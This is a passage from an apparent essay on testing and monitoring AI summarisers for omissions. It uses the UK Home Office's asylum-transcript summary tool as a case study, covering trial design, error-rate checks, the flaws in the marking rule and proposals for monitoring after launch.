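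Testing more records would not have helped, because the testers would have asked the same questions about each one. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it requires a random sample, and no one can randomly sample the questions people will ask. Even testers who thought of the recall could not have fixed everything, because by Blackwell's theorem no summary of limited length can be best for every decision.

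A doctor may think of Lyme disease after reading a summary that leaves out the patient's trip to Vermont. A lawyer may search old meeting summaries to find out when a company learned of a defect. Both have the same problem as the clerk, but they can find the missing information if the source still exists and they know to go back to it.

Once a new question is known, testing for it can be quick. Kuwahara and colleagues set their thresholds with 100 labelled documents, and *CARE* estimates model fees of $0.58 to $114 per 100 documents, using machine labels. An organisation can therefore treat each new use of its summaries as untested, and either test the summaries for that use or send readers to the source. It is hard to notice when a new use begins, because people don't need permission to read an old summary for a new reason.

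### Running beside the old process

A test with real cases can reveal missing facts that nobody thought to plant. Staff keep deciding from the source, while a second group decides the same cases from summaries. Nobody acts on the second group's decisions. If the two groups disagree more often than the noise floor, the summaries are changing decisions. Researchers can then examine the disagreements and run add-back tests on the facts the summaries left out.

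This doubles the work, and people may take less care over a decision that has no effect. It also covers only the decisions that staff make during the trial. A summariser that fails once in 1,000 cases will probably not fail in a trial of 300.

The alternative is to let some staff use the summaries in real work and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who don't. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, did this with a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 caseworkers used the tool in a first phase and 45 in a second, with 15 in the comparison group each time.

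Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing the transcripts. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups. None of the problems they found appeared to come from the tool, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

This is weak evidence about omissions, because specialists checked every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore provides little information about what caseworkers do with summaries that would have failed this check.

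The trial was also small, with 334 logged cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. If about half of all claims succeed, a trial this size has an 80% chance of detecting a 16-percentage-point change in the success rate, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in that rate, and the quality reviewers might have upheld either decision on a close case.

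### After the launch

The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring from the early stages of any wider use and a full evaluation after deployment. A week before the tool's launch, a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page still gave the pilot's 9% as the error rate. Norris (2026), then a Home Office minister, wrote in *Asylum*, a later answer to Parliament, that the tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that the approach to ongoing evaluation and feedback "is being set out". Norris added that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

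If readers of a summary also read the full transcript, an omission from the summary should matter less. But Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That may be too strong, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. The Home Office has not published evidence that would show whether readers skip parts of the transcript or read all of it faster.

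Specialists checked 203 of the tool's summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment, and that 30 of the 56 summaries assessed a second time failed again. Those 30 make up 15% of the sample.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The percentage also matters little, because a random sample of 203 measures a common failure about equally well whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. If this sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 10% and 20%. That is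 higher than in the pilot, although a change in the marking could explain the difference.

The marking rule is a more serious problem. Illingworth reports, from the Home Office's reply to a freedom-of-information request, that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores poorly for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score there can't make a summary fail. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how often summaries have serious omissions. A summary could leave out the event that made someone flee and still pass because it is consistent and gives a useful outline.

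Caseworkers can also report bad summaries by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. This count is a poor measure of how many summaries were bad, because a caseworker has to notice a gap before reporting it.

Asylum seekers may correct the record of their interview, but as Illingworth notes, they don't see the summary. They know what they said, so they are well placed to notice what the summary leaves out. Asking a random sample of them to check their summaries would be a cheap test. They would probably list some facts that are irrelevant to the claim, so someone would still have to work out which could change a decision.

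In October 2026, Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed that the borders inspectorate was considering an inspection. The Home Office replied that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

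### Monitoring that could find what the tests missed

An organisation can still run an experiment after releasing a summariser. Suppose an office makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a month and says yes to about half. If it keeps a random tenth of its cases on the old process, within a year it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.3 percentage points in the share of yes decisions. This could reveal a steady bias too small for a pilot with a few hundred cases to detect. It would not detect changes to individual decisions that cancel out, so the office would also need two people to decide some of the cases independently, one from the summary and one from the source.

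Working backwards from bad outcomes can uncover omissions that nobody foresaw. When a court overturns a decision or a patient reacts to a drug, an investigator can check whether the summary left out a fact that would have changed what happened. Nobody has to guess the question in advance, because someone has already made the decision. But this comes too late for the person affected, and it finds only harm that comes to light. A patient whose Lyme disease goes undiagnosed may never learn that a doctor could have tested for it. The method also can't supply a failure rate, because no one investigates the decisions that seemed to go well.

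Readers' searches offer an earlier warning of gaps. If doctors keep opening the full record to look for a pacemaker's model number, the summaries are missing something they need, and testers can add it to the facts they plant. These searches won't reveal missing facts that readers never think to look for.

The organisation should rerun the planted-fact tests whenever the model, the instructions or the format of the source changes. Better instructions sharply reduced major omissions in the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, and a careless edit could undo such an improvement. A program can check most planted facts, so the tests take little work to repeat and can run before each new version reaches its readers.
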